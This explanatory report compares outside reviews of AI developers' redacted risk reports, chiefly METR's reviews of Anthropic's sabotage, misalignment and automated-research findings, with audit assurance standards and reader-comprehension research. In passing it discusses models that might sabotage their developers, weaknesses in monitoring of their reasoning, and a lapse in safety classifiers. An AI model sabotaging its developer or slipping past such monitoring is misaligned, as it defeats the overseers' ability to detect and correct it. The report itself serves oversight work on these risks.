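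Yearly audits are too infrequent to solve this problem. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 the month after it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Even the six-monthly assessments proposed in a bill before Congress could miss a model's first months on sale.

A public report could therefore include a line such as "Do not rely on this report for any version other than 2.1, or after 30 September 2026." The verifier must also decide what counts as another version. If every small adjustment counts, the report may be valid for only days, but if only a new version number counts, the developer could change the model substantially and keep the number. One solution is for the report to expire after any change to the model, its tools or its safeguards unless the developer repeats a fixed set of the withheld tasks and the verifier confirms that the results have not materially changed.

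Reassuring findings should expire sooner than warnings, because new tools and more skilled users can overturn a claim that an ability is absent.

### Withdrawing a report without revealing why

A verifier that withdraws its report may have to withhold the reason. For example, if it disclosed that a new way of questioning the model had produced much better laboratory advice, attackers would look for that method.

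One approach is to give every report that ends early the same label, such as "no longer in force". Suppose 20 reports end early in a year, 16 because of new versions and four because the verifier learned that the model was more dangerous than stated. A separate label for withdrawn reports would point attackers to those four, but with a shared label, any given report has only a one in five chance of being among them. This protection is weak because releases are usually public, so people will guess that something is wrong if a report ends early and the model has not changed. The verifier also cannot explain only the harmless cases, because its silence about the others would identify them.

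It is probably better to announce a withdrawal publicly, even though this will raise suspicion. Knowing only that a report was withdrawn gives an attacker little practical help, while hiding the withdrawal would leave legislators relying on a figure the verifier no longer believes. The notice could read: "We have withdrawn our report of 4 May 2026 on version 2.1. Do not rely on it." The verifier would give the full reasons to the cleared committee the same day, and publish them if they later became safe to release.

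A short delay is justified if the notice would point attackers to a weakness the developer can fix within days. A government body should set the limit on this delay, because the developer benefits from every extra day. The cleared committee should still learn of the problem at once. When the notice appears, the developer should have to remove the old conclusion from its launch page and advertising. The verifier should leave the withdrawn report online with the notice on its first page, so that anyone following an old link sees both.

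## Existing reviews of redacted technology risk reports, judged by audit rules

Outside reviewers have already read material that AI developers withheld and published conclusions about it. The best documented examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. They cover misalignment, in which AI models act against their developer's wishes, and the automation of research. None covers biology, but they show how a verifier can report on evidence the public cannot see, and readers can use the audit rules to judge how far to trust each conclusion.

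To judge a review of a redacted risk report by audit rules, a reader needs to find the exact statement under review, the criteria for it, and the evidence the reviewer saw. The reader also needs to know whether the reviewer tested that evidence and whether the developer could change the review before publication. METR does not give a level of assurance, so placing its reviews on the audit scale is only a comparison.

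### The statements METR examined

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on the same day in October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covered a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

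METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* came out in May. Anthropic had stated that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) was very low. Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October and the section on automated R&D in November.

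An auditor would probably have refused most of these statements because "very low" is too vague. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of an effect large enough to concern it. It did not specify how improbable such an effect must be for the risk to count as very low. thezvi made the same complaint about the August report, writing that nobody seems to have a strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium".

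METR reviewed Anthropic's argument by rating each claim on whether the evidence was clearly presented and whether the reasoning supported the claim, then stating whether it agreed. These standards are useful for judging an argument, but they don't measure risk. Two reviewers could find the argument clear and well reasoned, yet one could call the risk low and the other very low.

Anthropic's statement about how much AI had sped up its research was easier to check. Its early warning threshold for automated AI research is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the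 true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

A verifier would have to do more work on a result this close to the threshold, as in the IAASB's example of a 9% error rate against a 10% limit. The public version also omits that Anthropic itself considered it plausible that it had crossed the threshold, which matters because Anthropic's safety policy ties several planned protections to it. An auditor would ask Anthropic to disclose the doubt, and could treat a refusal as a material misstatement. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

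### What METR saw and how it tested it

For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review, sample data from earlier tests and some internal evidence behind a past decision on a safety threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that Anthropic had shared everything its researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. This confirmation resembles the written one that ISAE 3000 requires from a responsible party. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

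METR tried to test Anthropic's answers by asking the company to let employees read them, and by arranging private interviews with staff who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could also approach other employees. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview provides little evidence. If one in five suitable employees knew of an error in the answers, interviewing one employee at random would have a 20% chance of reaching someone who knew, and interviewing ten would have an 89% chance. Volunteers are not a random sample, because people who doubt their employer's answers may be more or less willing to come forward.

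A follow-up question from METR had more effect, leading Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which reviewers use as evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. There is no sign that the first answer was dishonest.

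Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computation it had used to train one model than another, which METR could not check directly. Those estimates and the details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were the only redactions that METR considered material to its assessment. An auditor would look for other evidence, and METR had some, because it had measured both models' abilities on software tasks itself. If that evidence were not enough, the auditor would qualify the part of the conclusion that covered Opus 4.1.

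In the March 2026 review, METR read five redacted passages and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic disclosed that an automated check had failed to run on 4% of its training tasks. Its staff had looked over the unchecked tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which substantially reduced METR's concern. This treatment of the unchecked tasks is close to the PCAOB's rule for items an auditor cannot examine.

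Anthropic also privately told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments. An auditor providing reasonable assurance would likewise have to reconsider its risk assessment.

The May review found that Anthropic, in summarizing a survey of a small number of its staff about what the model could do, had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, framing and coarse questions. A verifier who checked only the arithmetic would have found the miscount but not these larger weaknesses in the survey.

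METR's access narrowed and then widened in late 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". For the November review, METR collected internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Brinsa. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

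That work also produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. This makes the assessment closer to a direct engagement than to a check of Anthropic's figure. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty.

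### What METR wrote about the redactions

METR assessed how much text Anthropic had redacted in 2025, whether the public reasons fitted the removed text, whether the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's was reasonable, and whether any removed text was material to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified on balance, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred.

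METR's one request was that Anthropic publish a summary of some of the removed text, because it helped to justify conclusions about the models' abilities. Anthropic did so. A verifier of the developer's biology trial could make the same request. If the developer removed a page on how it chose the tasks, the verifier might ask it to publish how many candidate tasks there were, who rejected some of them and on what general grounds.

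In March 2026, METR also checked the reasons Anthropic gave for its five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labeled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although some information in one passage could have been released with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

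These checks covered text that Anthropic had written into the report and then removed. Anthropic had also given METR information in private correspondence that never appeared in the report, and METR did not review whether the report should have included it. Audit rules on completeness are meant to close this gap. If a developer leaves an awkward fact out of its first draft, a reviewer who examines only the redactions could find them all justified and still miss the omission.

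Even when a redaction is marked, readers may learn very little about what was removed. For example, one entry in the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", without giving the appendix's subject.

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that examples withheld from the public report led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. An auditor could treat the omission as a material misstatement if the criteria required the information. A developer may have good security reasons for withholding such examples, but it can still publish a general warning that they weaken its case.

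A month later the redactions were much larger. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

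Under audit rules this is not a scope limitation, because METR had seen the evidence. But readers could no longer judge the work. The summary of procedures in an assurance report is supposed to prevent this problem, and METR's table is a reasonable substitute for part of that summary. A biosecurity report could copy a shorter statement from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. Near the top, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

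### Who could change the review

Anthropic had some control over each of these publications. It checked the 2025 review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. METR informally understood that the check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. In October 2026, according to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review. It removed nothing, and their conclusions stayed the same.

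A developer's right to veto a review can affect it even if the developer never uses that right. A reviewer who expects a veto may soften the wording in advance, and nobody outside would know. The public also sees only the reviews that the developer is willing to release. If Anthropic had blocked a hostile review by METR, readers might never have learned that it existed.

The November terms were better. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) records that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted text. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa.

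Alongside its own reports, Anthropic has also published reviews by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and, in August 2026, a review of the misalignment section by its own model, Claude. These reviews can catch mistakes, and thezvi shared a concern that Claude had raised. But neither the staff nor the model is independent of Anthropic, so their reviews could not count as assurance however critical they were.

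### How METR worded agreement and doubt

METR's basic form of conclusion is "we agree", a positive statement closer to the "in our opinion" of reasonable assurance than to the "nothing has come to our attention" of limited assurance. But METR's work was often closer to limited assurance, because it relied heavily on asking questions and on Anthropic's own documents. A reader used to audit reports could therefore overestimate how much work supports the conclusion.

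The 2025 wording was not fully consistent. METR agreed in its summary that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", but later agreed that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 was "very low", which was Anthropic's term. ISAE 3000 requires the verifier to identify the statement and conclude on it, which would have exposed the difference. A similar slip with the 10-point biology figure might be to agree in the summary that the model gives novices "little help".

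METR also grades its objections. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, a significant one introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and a critical one is likely to affect the key conclusion. An early version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. Audit clients also correct errors before publication, which usually improves the statement.

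The grades don't correspond exactly to materiality. METR asks whether an issue changes the conclusion about catastrophic risk, while an auditor asks whether it could reasonably change the decisions of the report's users. A legislator might want stricter rules because of a "significant" weakness in a developer's tests, even if METR still thought the risk very low.

In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about one of the four main claims supporting that rating and only mostly agreed with another. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. METR (2026) also reviewed a 3 March revision of the report, but advised readers to use its review of the 11 February original. It expected the final public text to match the revision in content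 but perhaps not in wording, whereas an auditor would have to tie its conclusion to one exact text.

In its May review, METR agreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on that evidence. It was persuaded instead by its own tests and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

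An auditor could give a clean conclusion on the statement "the risk is very low", using evidence from any source, if the criteria were exact enough. The same auditor would give an adverse conclusion on the statement "our report shows that the risk is very low". A developer that wanted good publicity would quote the clean conclusion, so the terms of an engagement should specify which statement the auditor examines.

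The October review agreed only weakly with Anthropic that the risk was low. This was Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A light review of the developer's own account cannot support much assurance on a claim that something, such as misalignment, is absent.

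In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. On the threshold alone, the nearest audit grade is a disclaimer, because the evidence was too uncertain to show whether the models had crossed it, even though METR had good access. The team was not unanimous on the related question of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October, and METR wrote that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. An audit firm settles such disagreements privately and issues a single opinion, so METR's openness here gave readers more information.

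### The closest biological cases

Most published outside work on biology is testing or marking, rather than a conclusion on a developer's statement. The clearest example is SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which measures the model directly and states no level of assurance.

Deloitte and outside experts supplied evidence on Claude Opus 4, and the 2025 system card gave readers Anthropic's interpretation of it. The experts did not publish a conclusion on whether Anthropic had weighed the evidence fairly, so their involvement gives readers no assurance about Anthropic's decision. Anthropic says it shared the complete assessment with testing partners, which gave them the access a verifier needs. But they did not publish a conclusion either, and readers get assurance only when someone independent reports one.

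MCNAIR published an outside review of Anthropic's conclusion on novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1. It appears to have worked from published documents, because it could only estimate how many experts took part in the exercises. The review is useful for finding weaknesses in the argument, but it could not have discovered a missing participant or a wrongly marked answer.

A reader can tell these roles apart by checking whether the outsider explicitly takes responsibility for a conclusion about the developer's statement. An outsider who writes only "we tested the model", "we marked the answers" or "we advised on the method" has not done so. In the invented case, a system card that thanked a university for reviewing the biology tasks would not show that anyone outside the developer had checked the 10-point figure.

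### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

The August report is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026. In it, Anthropic found that one of its own earlier statements about biological risk had been too reassuring. In February, it had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". According to thezvi, it retroactively changed that rating to "low" in August.

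A blog post that shares the report's name, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes the change to an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it appears to be the lapse affecting contractor chats that The Next Web reported. The incident therefore concerned a safeguard that was not running rather than a finding about what a model could do.

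Asking staff would not have revealed the gap in February, so a verifier would have had to test the filters. If the developer had 40 separate systems and the filters were off on one, testing ten systems at random would have a 25% chance of finding it. To give reasonable assurance on the filters, a verifier would need to test all 40 systems or find a central record it could trust.

A verifier that had given a clean conclusion in February would also have had a duty to respond to the discovery. Instead, readers had to rely on Anthropic alone to tell them that the February rating no longer held.

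There seems to be no published outside review of this part of the August report. METR reviewed the sections on automated R&D and misalignment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so when thezvi wrote. thezvi credited Anthropic for disclosing so many mistakes, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". An independent verifier with access to the full incident records could test that assumption.

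### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires independent audits of large technology companies, with some findings left out of the public version. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act of 2022, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an audit every year. Auditors check whether the company has met its obligations under the Act, including the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436, adopted in 2023 to supplement the Act, requires auditors to reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance.

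The company must give its auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years, or have sold it related services in the previous 12 months. METR's access, by contrast, depended on agreements with Anthropic.

An auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" generally means that the company complied but the auditor recommends improvements, so it is not usually equivalent to a qualified conclusion. If the auditor cannot examine something or reach an opinion on it, it must explain why, which serves as a disclaimer. There is no "except for" grade, and a single negative conclusion on any obligation makes the overall opinion negative.

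Readers can therefore learn very little from the overall grade. If a company has 30 obligations and an independent 5% chance of failing each one, it has a 79% chance of a negative opinion. A company that breaks one minor rule gets the same negative opinion as one that breaks most of them. Readers have to look at the separate conclusions, as they would with a biology report that covered several parts of a trial.

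Companies published the first round of reports in late 2024, and auditors gave several large services negative conclusions on some obligations. Under the Act, a company that receives a negative opinion, or a positive one with comments, must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and either adopt them or justify not doing so. METR's reviews do not trigger a similar requirement.

The redaction rules are the most useful part for withheld AI findings. Under Article 42, a company may remove information from the public report if publishing it might reveal confidential information, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. It must send the complete report to the European Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. Under a similar law, an AI developer could hide its biology tasks from the public but not from the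 regulator. But the company still makes the first decision about what to remove, so a regulator without biologists might accept a weak reason.

A common criticism of these audits is that their criteria are inexact. The Act requires measures against social risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but it does not specify how much a measure must reduce a risk, so much depends on benchmarks that the company proposes. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a platform published a list of its advertisements, but it is much harder to give the same assurance that the platform has done enough to protect public debate. Requiring a high level of assurance does not make the criteria more exact. A law that required reasonable assurance that an AI model was "adequately safe" would have the same problem.

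Another criticism is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. The limits on fees and other services help, but an auditor still has reason to want next year's contract.

### The cases on the audit scale

The placements below compare the work and wording with audit practice. Only the Digital Services Act audits have a formal level of assurance.

| Case | Nearest place on the audit scale | Reason |
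|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025, sabotage risk | Limited assurance, with a possible qualification on Opus 4.1 | METR saw the unredacted report and questioned Anthropic, but interviewed one employee and could not verify some material estimates |
| METR, March 2026, sabotage risk | Limited assurance, qualified | METR agreed with the rating but found significant weaknesses in the evidence for it |
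| METR, May 2026, automated R&D | Clean on the risk rating; adverse on whether the report supports it | METR's agreement rested on evidence from outside Anthropic's report |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026, misalignment | Below limited assurance | They read only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication |
| METR, November 2026, automated R&D | Limited assurance on low risk; disclaimer on the threshold | METR had wide access, but the evidence did not settle whether the models had crossed the line |
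| METR, November 2026, speed of progress | Direct engagement, no level | METR made its own estimate, and readers could not see most of the key evidence |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct engagement, no level | SecureBio ran its own biology tests and did not check a statement by OpenAI |
| Deloitte and outside experts on Claude Opus 4 | No assurance | They supplied evidence, and Anthropic drew the conclusion |
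| MCNAIR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | No assurance | It apparently had no access to the withheld evidence |
| Anthropic, August 2026, biological weapons risk | No assurance | Anthropic found and reported the filter gap itself, with no published outside review |
| Digital Services Act audits | Reasonable assurance, graded | The law sets the level and gives auditors access, though some criteria are vague |

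## Whether readers understand the two levels, and whether another scale would serve better

A verifier's correctly worded conclusion can still mislead legislators who miss the difference between "in our opinion" and "nothing has come to our attention". Accounting researchers have tested for more than 20 years whether readers notice this difference, and their results conflict. Many readers are inattentive, and recent experiments suggest that those who do read attentively can tell reasonable from limited assurance but trust limited assurance more than auditors do.

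### The auditors' own warning

The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents auditors of US public companies, wrote to the PCAOB that the general public and intended users frequently misunderstand limited assurance and may assume that a review, like an examination, provides reasonable assurance. The Center saw less risk of misunderstanding with an examination, because an examination gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit. The letter draws on discussions with audit firms and does not measure what readers understand.

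The Center also described contracts that call for an "audit" when the parties would accept agreed-upon procedures, which give no assurance. A legislature that required an "audit" of AI biosecurity findings without specifying a level of assurance could likewise let developers choose an engagement that gives none.

### Experiments in which the level made little difference

In 1997 the IAASB's predecessor proposed that readers should infer the level of assurance partly from a description of the work. Roebuck, Simnett and Ho tested this idea on shareholders in *Understanding assurance services reports* (2000). Some shareholders read reports that described more work than others did, and the reports also differed in whether they covered past or future information. Shareholders attached more assurance to reports on past information, but the amount of work described made no difference.

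That result casts doubt on ISAE 3000's reliance on a summary of the work to show readers how much assurance a limited conclusion gives. The experiment is old and predates the compulsory statement that limited assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. Even so, a verifier of the developer's biology trial should not expect legislators to work out what "we re-marked 30 of the 100 attempts" implies. The verifier could add that if two of the 100 marks were wrong, a sample of 30 would miss both about half the time.

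In *Assurance of sustainability reports*, Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009) used a questionnaire to test how reliable readers found a company's environmental and social information. Readers found it more reliable when it came with assurance, but the level of assurance (limited or reasonable) had no significant overall effect.

Sheldon and Jenkins (2020), in *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance*, reached a similar result with 153 Americans who had recently bought shares but did not trade for a living. Each read about the greenhouse gas emissions of a fictional drinks company, with no assurance, limited assurance or reasonable assurance from an accounting firm. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the believability of the company's report at an average of 1.77 with either no assurance or limited assurance, and 1.80 with reasonable assurance.

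One reason may be that people assume someone has checked a company's figures. Sheldon and Jenkins asked the participants who had seen no assurance report how much the emissions figures had been verified. Of 67 people, 62 thought there had been some verification and 52 thought at least a moderate amount. If readers of AI system cards make the same assumption, a developer that publishes an unchecked 10-point figure already gets some of the credibility that a verifier is supposed to provide. Sheldon and Jenkins raise the possibility of requiring companies to state when nobody has provided assurance, which would cost a developer almost nothing.

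### Experiments in which readers told the levels apart

The largest of these experiments, reported in *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance* (Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett, 2003), gave 792 shareholders either a traditional high-assurance report or one of four kinds of report then in use for the lower level, "moderate" assurance. The four kinds were an opinion on the procedures, the negative form, a positive form, and a positive form with a paragraph on limitations. Shareholders generally saw less assurance in the moderate reports than in the high-assurance report. According to Sheldon and Jenkins, this held for three of the four kinds, including the negative form.

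The only difference among the four moderate reports was that shareholders saw more assurance in the opinion on procedures than in the positive form with limitations. Replacing "nothing has come to our attention" with a positive sentence might therefore do little by itself to change how much readers trust a limited conclusion.

Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, compared ordinary readers with people who do assurance work. They showed 117 MBA students and 110 experienced auditors a fictional electronics company's statement about its water use, with either limited or reasonable assurance. Participants rated on 11-point scales how confident they were that the statement was fairly stated, accurate and complete. Both groups were less confident in the statement when it had limited assurance. The students trusted that version more than the auditors did, but the two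 groups were similarly confident in the version with reasonable assurance.

The students knew that the assurance was limited, and knew from the report that the work was substantially less in scope, but they did not reduce their confidence as much as the auditors did. Careless reading does not explain their excess trust, because Bhaskar and colleagues asked them which level the report gave, corrected those who answered wrongly and made them try again before continuing. The auditors' ratings are not necessarily right, since nobody knows how often such statements are wrong. The audit firm KPMG helped fund the study, and audit firms can charge more for reasonable assurance.

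In *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance* (Quick and Yalçin, 2025), financial analysts in Turkey read an invented construction company's report on fighting bribery. On a seven-point scale, they rated the level of assurance at 5.15 when it was reasonable and 4.30 when it was limited. Their average trust in the report was 3.52 without assurance, 4.74 with limited assurance and 5.34 with reasonable assurance.

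Limited assurance thus produced about two thirds of the total gain in trust. In the earlier risk calculation, which used invented inputs, limited assurance lowered the chance of error from 30% to 22%, only about a third of the reduction under reasonable assurance, which lowered it to 6.7%. This comparison is only suggestive because trust scores and error rates are different quantities, but the difference is in the same direction as the gap between students and auditors.

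The analysts' trust also depended on who provided the assurance. It rose from 4.30 at the limited level to 5.57 at the reasonable level when the provider was a firm other than the company's financial auditor, but was about 5.1 or 5.2 at both levels when the company's own auditor provided it. Analysts considered the company's own auditor more competent, which may have made up for the lighter work done for limited assurance. An AI verifier that is new to a developer would not warrant the same allowance.

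### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement may come from what information the reports give about the other level. Sheldon and Jenkins describe an earlier experiment in which less-informed readers could distinguish the levels only if both reports contained a sentence comparing the two levels. Under current rules, only limited assurance reports contain such a sentence. A verifier could easily add one to its reasonable assurance report on the biology trial: "This is the higher of two levels of assurance. We did more work than limited assurance requires."

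The layout of a report may also matter. *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* describes an experiment that presented sustainability assurance either separately from assurance on the accounts or combined with it. The level of assurance affected investors' judgments only under some conditions. If a public report combined assurance on a biology trial with assurance on a developer's computer security, readers might similarly find it harder to notice the level of each.

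The exclusion of inattentive readers is a more serious problem. Quick and Yalçin received 237 usable responses but dropped 121 from people who could not correctly say whether the bribery report had assurance or who had provided it. Among the remaining responses, the level of assurance had a statistically significant overall effect (p = 0.013). With the dropped responses included, the effect was not significant (p = 0.466). Sheldon and Jenkins dropped 107 of 260 people, mostly for failing similar checks or misreading the company's performance.

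Readers may confuse the two levels even after being given definitions. In *Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026), researchers in Egypt gave 87 business students definitions of the levels and then showed them assurance reports on an invented energy company. Of the 87, 39 (45%) could not identify the level they had seen. The other 48 reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance on all six measures, including how far they would rely on the information. But every student saw the limited report first, so some of the difference may have come from the order or from seeing the two reports side by side.

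Excluding readers who failed a test is reasonable if a researcher wants to know how people react to a level of assurance they have noticed. But the results cannot show that a typical reader will understand the wording, so they are a poor guide to what the public will do with a verifier's report.

### Noticing the level and acting on it

Readers who recognise that one level of assurance is higher do not always decide differently because of it. The Turkish analysts trusted the company's report more when it had reasonable assurance, but the level did not significantly affect whether they would recommend or buy the company's shares. *Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?* (Schneider, 2020) compared four levels of accountants' involvement. Participants' risk assessments suggested that more assurance was worth paying for, but the amounts they invested suggested that it was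 not.

Limited assurance can count against a company. In *Does the level of assurance statement on environmental disclosure affect investor assessment?*, Rivière-Giordano, Giordano-Spring and Cho (2018) tested 108 financial analysts and found that they were less likely to recommend a company with low-level assurance than one with none. Environmental assurance was voluntary in France at the time, so the analysts may have wondered why a company that could choose its level had chosen the lower one.

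If readers of biosecurity findings reacted this way, developers would have an incentive to avoid verifiers. A developer with limited assurance would lose credit for admitting that it was limited, while one with no assurance might benefit because readers assumed somebody had checked. A law that required either limited assurance or better, or a prominent notice that there was none, would remove much of that advantage.

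Some readers also confuse assurance with good performance. In Sheldon and Jenkins' experiment, participants rated the drinks company as an investment from −3 to +3. When its emissions were much worse than the industry average, it scored −1.41 without assurance and −0.27 with limited assurance, although the accountants had only confirmed the bad figures. Similarly, a developer that admitted its model exceeded its 10-point limit might seem safer if a verifier had provided assurance on the admission, although the admission does not reduce what the model can do, even if it is a sign of honesty.

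### Frightened and partisan readers

None of these experiments tested a claim about weapons. The participants judged claims about water use, emissions or bribery, usually as investors or analysts, and had no reason to fear for their own safety. Most had business training or investing experience. Many members of the public, and some legislators, have probably never read an assurance report.

Sheldon and Jenkins' results on good and bad news carry over best to withheld AI biosecurity findings. Without assurance, their participants found the drinks company's report more believable when it admitted poor performance (2.10) than when it reported good performance (1.44). Limited assurance raised the good-news score to 2.08, while reasonable assurance raised it only to 1.65, which was not a significant improvement. These groups had between 18 and 33 people, so limited assurance, the lower level,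 may have scored higher than reasonable assurance by chance.

The developer's 10-point figure favours the developer. If legislators react as those participants did, they will doubt the figure on its own, and a clean limited-assurance conclusion will remove much of that doubt. This would do harm if the figure was wrong and legislators relaxed a safeguard because of it. They would need less verification to believe an admission that the model exceeds the limit.

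Readers with strong views on AI may interpret the same sentence in opposite ways. A supporter of the developer could quote "nothing has come to our attention" as proof of safety, and an opponent could quote "limited" as evidence that the developer obstructed the verifier. These are predictions rather than experimental results. The nearest research, *Do Environmental Responsibility Views Influence Investors’ Use of Environmental Performance and Assurance*, concerns investors who differ in how much they value environmental performance. It recommends that standard setters allow for such differences when writing assurance guidance.

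Fear could also make readers react more strongly to the word "limited". In research on scientific and health claims, people tend to assume that evidence is good when its quality isn't labeled, and they react more to a label of poor quality than to one of high quality. A frightened reader might therefore treat limited assurance as an alarm, unlike the students who trusted it too much. It is hard to say which reaction would be more common.

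Researchers could run an inexpensive experiment to test whether readers understand the two levels. They could give legislative staff and members of the public one of the two specimen reports on the biology trial, with either the reassuring 10-point figure or a warning. They would record each person's views on AI beforehand. Afterwards they would ask for the percentage chance that the developer's statement is wrong, because a percentage, unlike a confidence score, could be compared with a verifier's own estimate. They should also ask whether the verifier had re-marked every attempt and whether the model is safe, and keep everyone's answers, including those of people who misread the report.

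### Why the IAASB kept its wording

When the IAASB proposed the current version of ISAE 3000 in 2011, most respondents supported its definitions, but many wanted a clearer distinction between the levels. Some found the difference between an "acceptably low" level of risk and one "acceptable in the circumstances" too subtle. Others suggested describing reasonable assurance as "high but not absolute" or limited assurance as "moderate".

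The IAASB refused because it had settled the definitions in 2003, after publishing three drafts for comment, and did not want to reopen them. It also thought that labels such as "positive" and "negative" assurance tended to understate how much assurance a limited engagement provides. It rejected "high" and "moderate" because neither it nor practitioners could state precise levels for such a wide variety of subjects.

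The reasoning about precision is weak, because "moderate" is no more exact than "limited". The profession also already uses the rejected description, since the Center for Audit Quality called reasonable assurance "a high but not absolute level of assurance" in its letter. The worry about underplaying limited assurance is hard to reconcile with the later finding by Bhaskar and colleagues that students gave it too much credit by auditors' standards, so a less flattering label might have served those readers better.

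Still, there is a practical case for keeping the current wording. Verifiers, regulators and courts have used it for years, and the experiment by Hasan and colleagues suggests that new wording might change readers' understanding very little. The IAASB has kept both levels in its newer standard for sustainability reports. Its 2025 model reports for that standard show only the possible position, structure and general content of the summary of work in a limited assurance report. Each verifier must therefore write the summary itself, and readers of a limited conclusion depend on that part of the report most.

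### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale in January 2026, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. They argue that outsiders should not rely on companies to check their own work, and cannot rely on transparency alone because many details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. The levels are meant to show how much an auditor took on trust.

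At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the company's systems, internal processes and risks as a whole.

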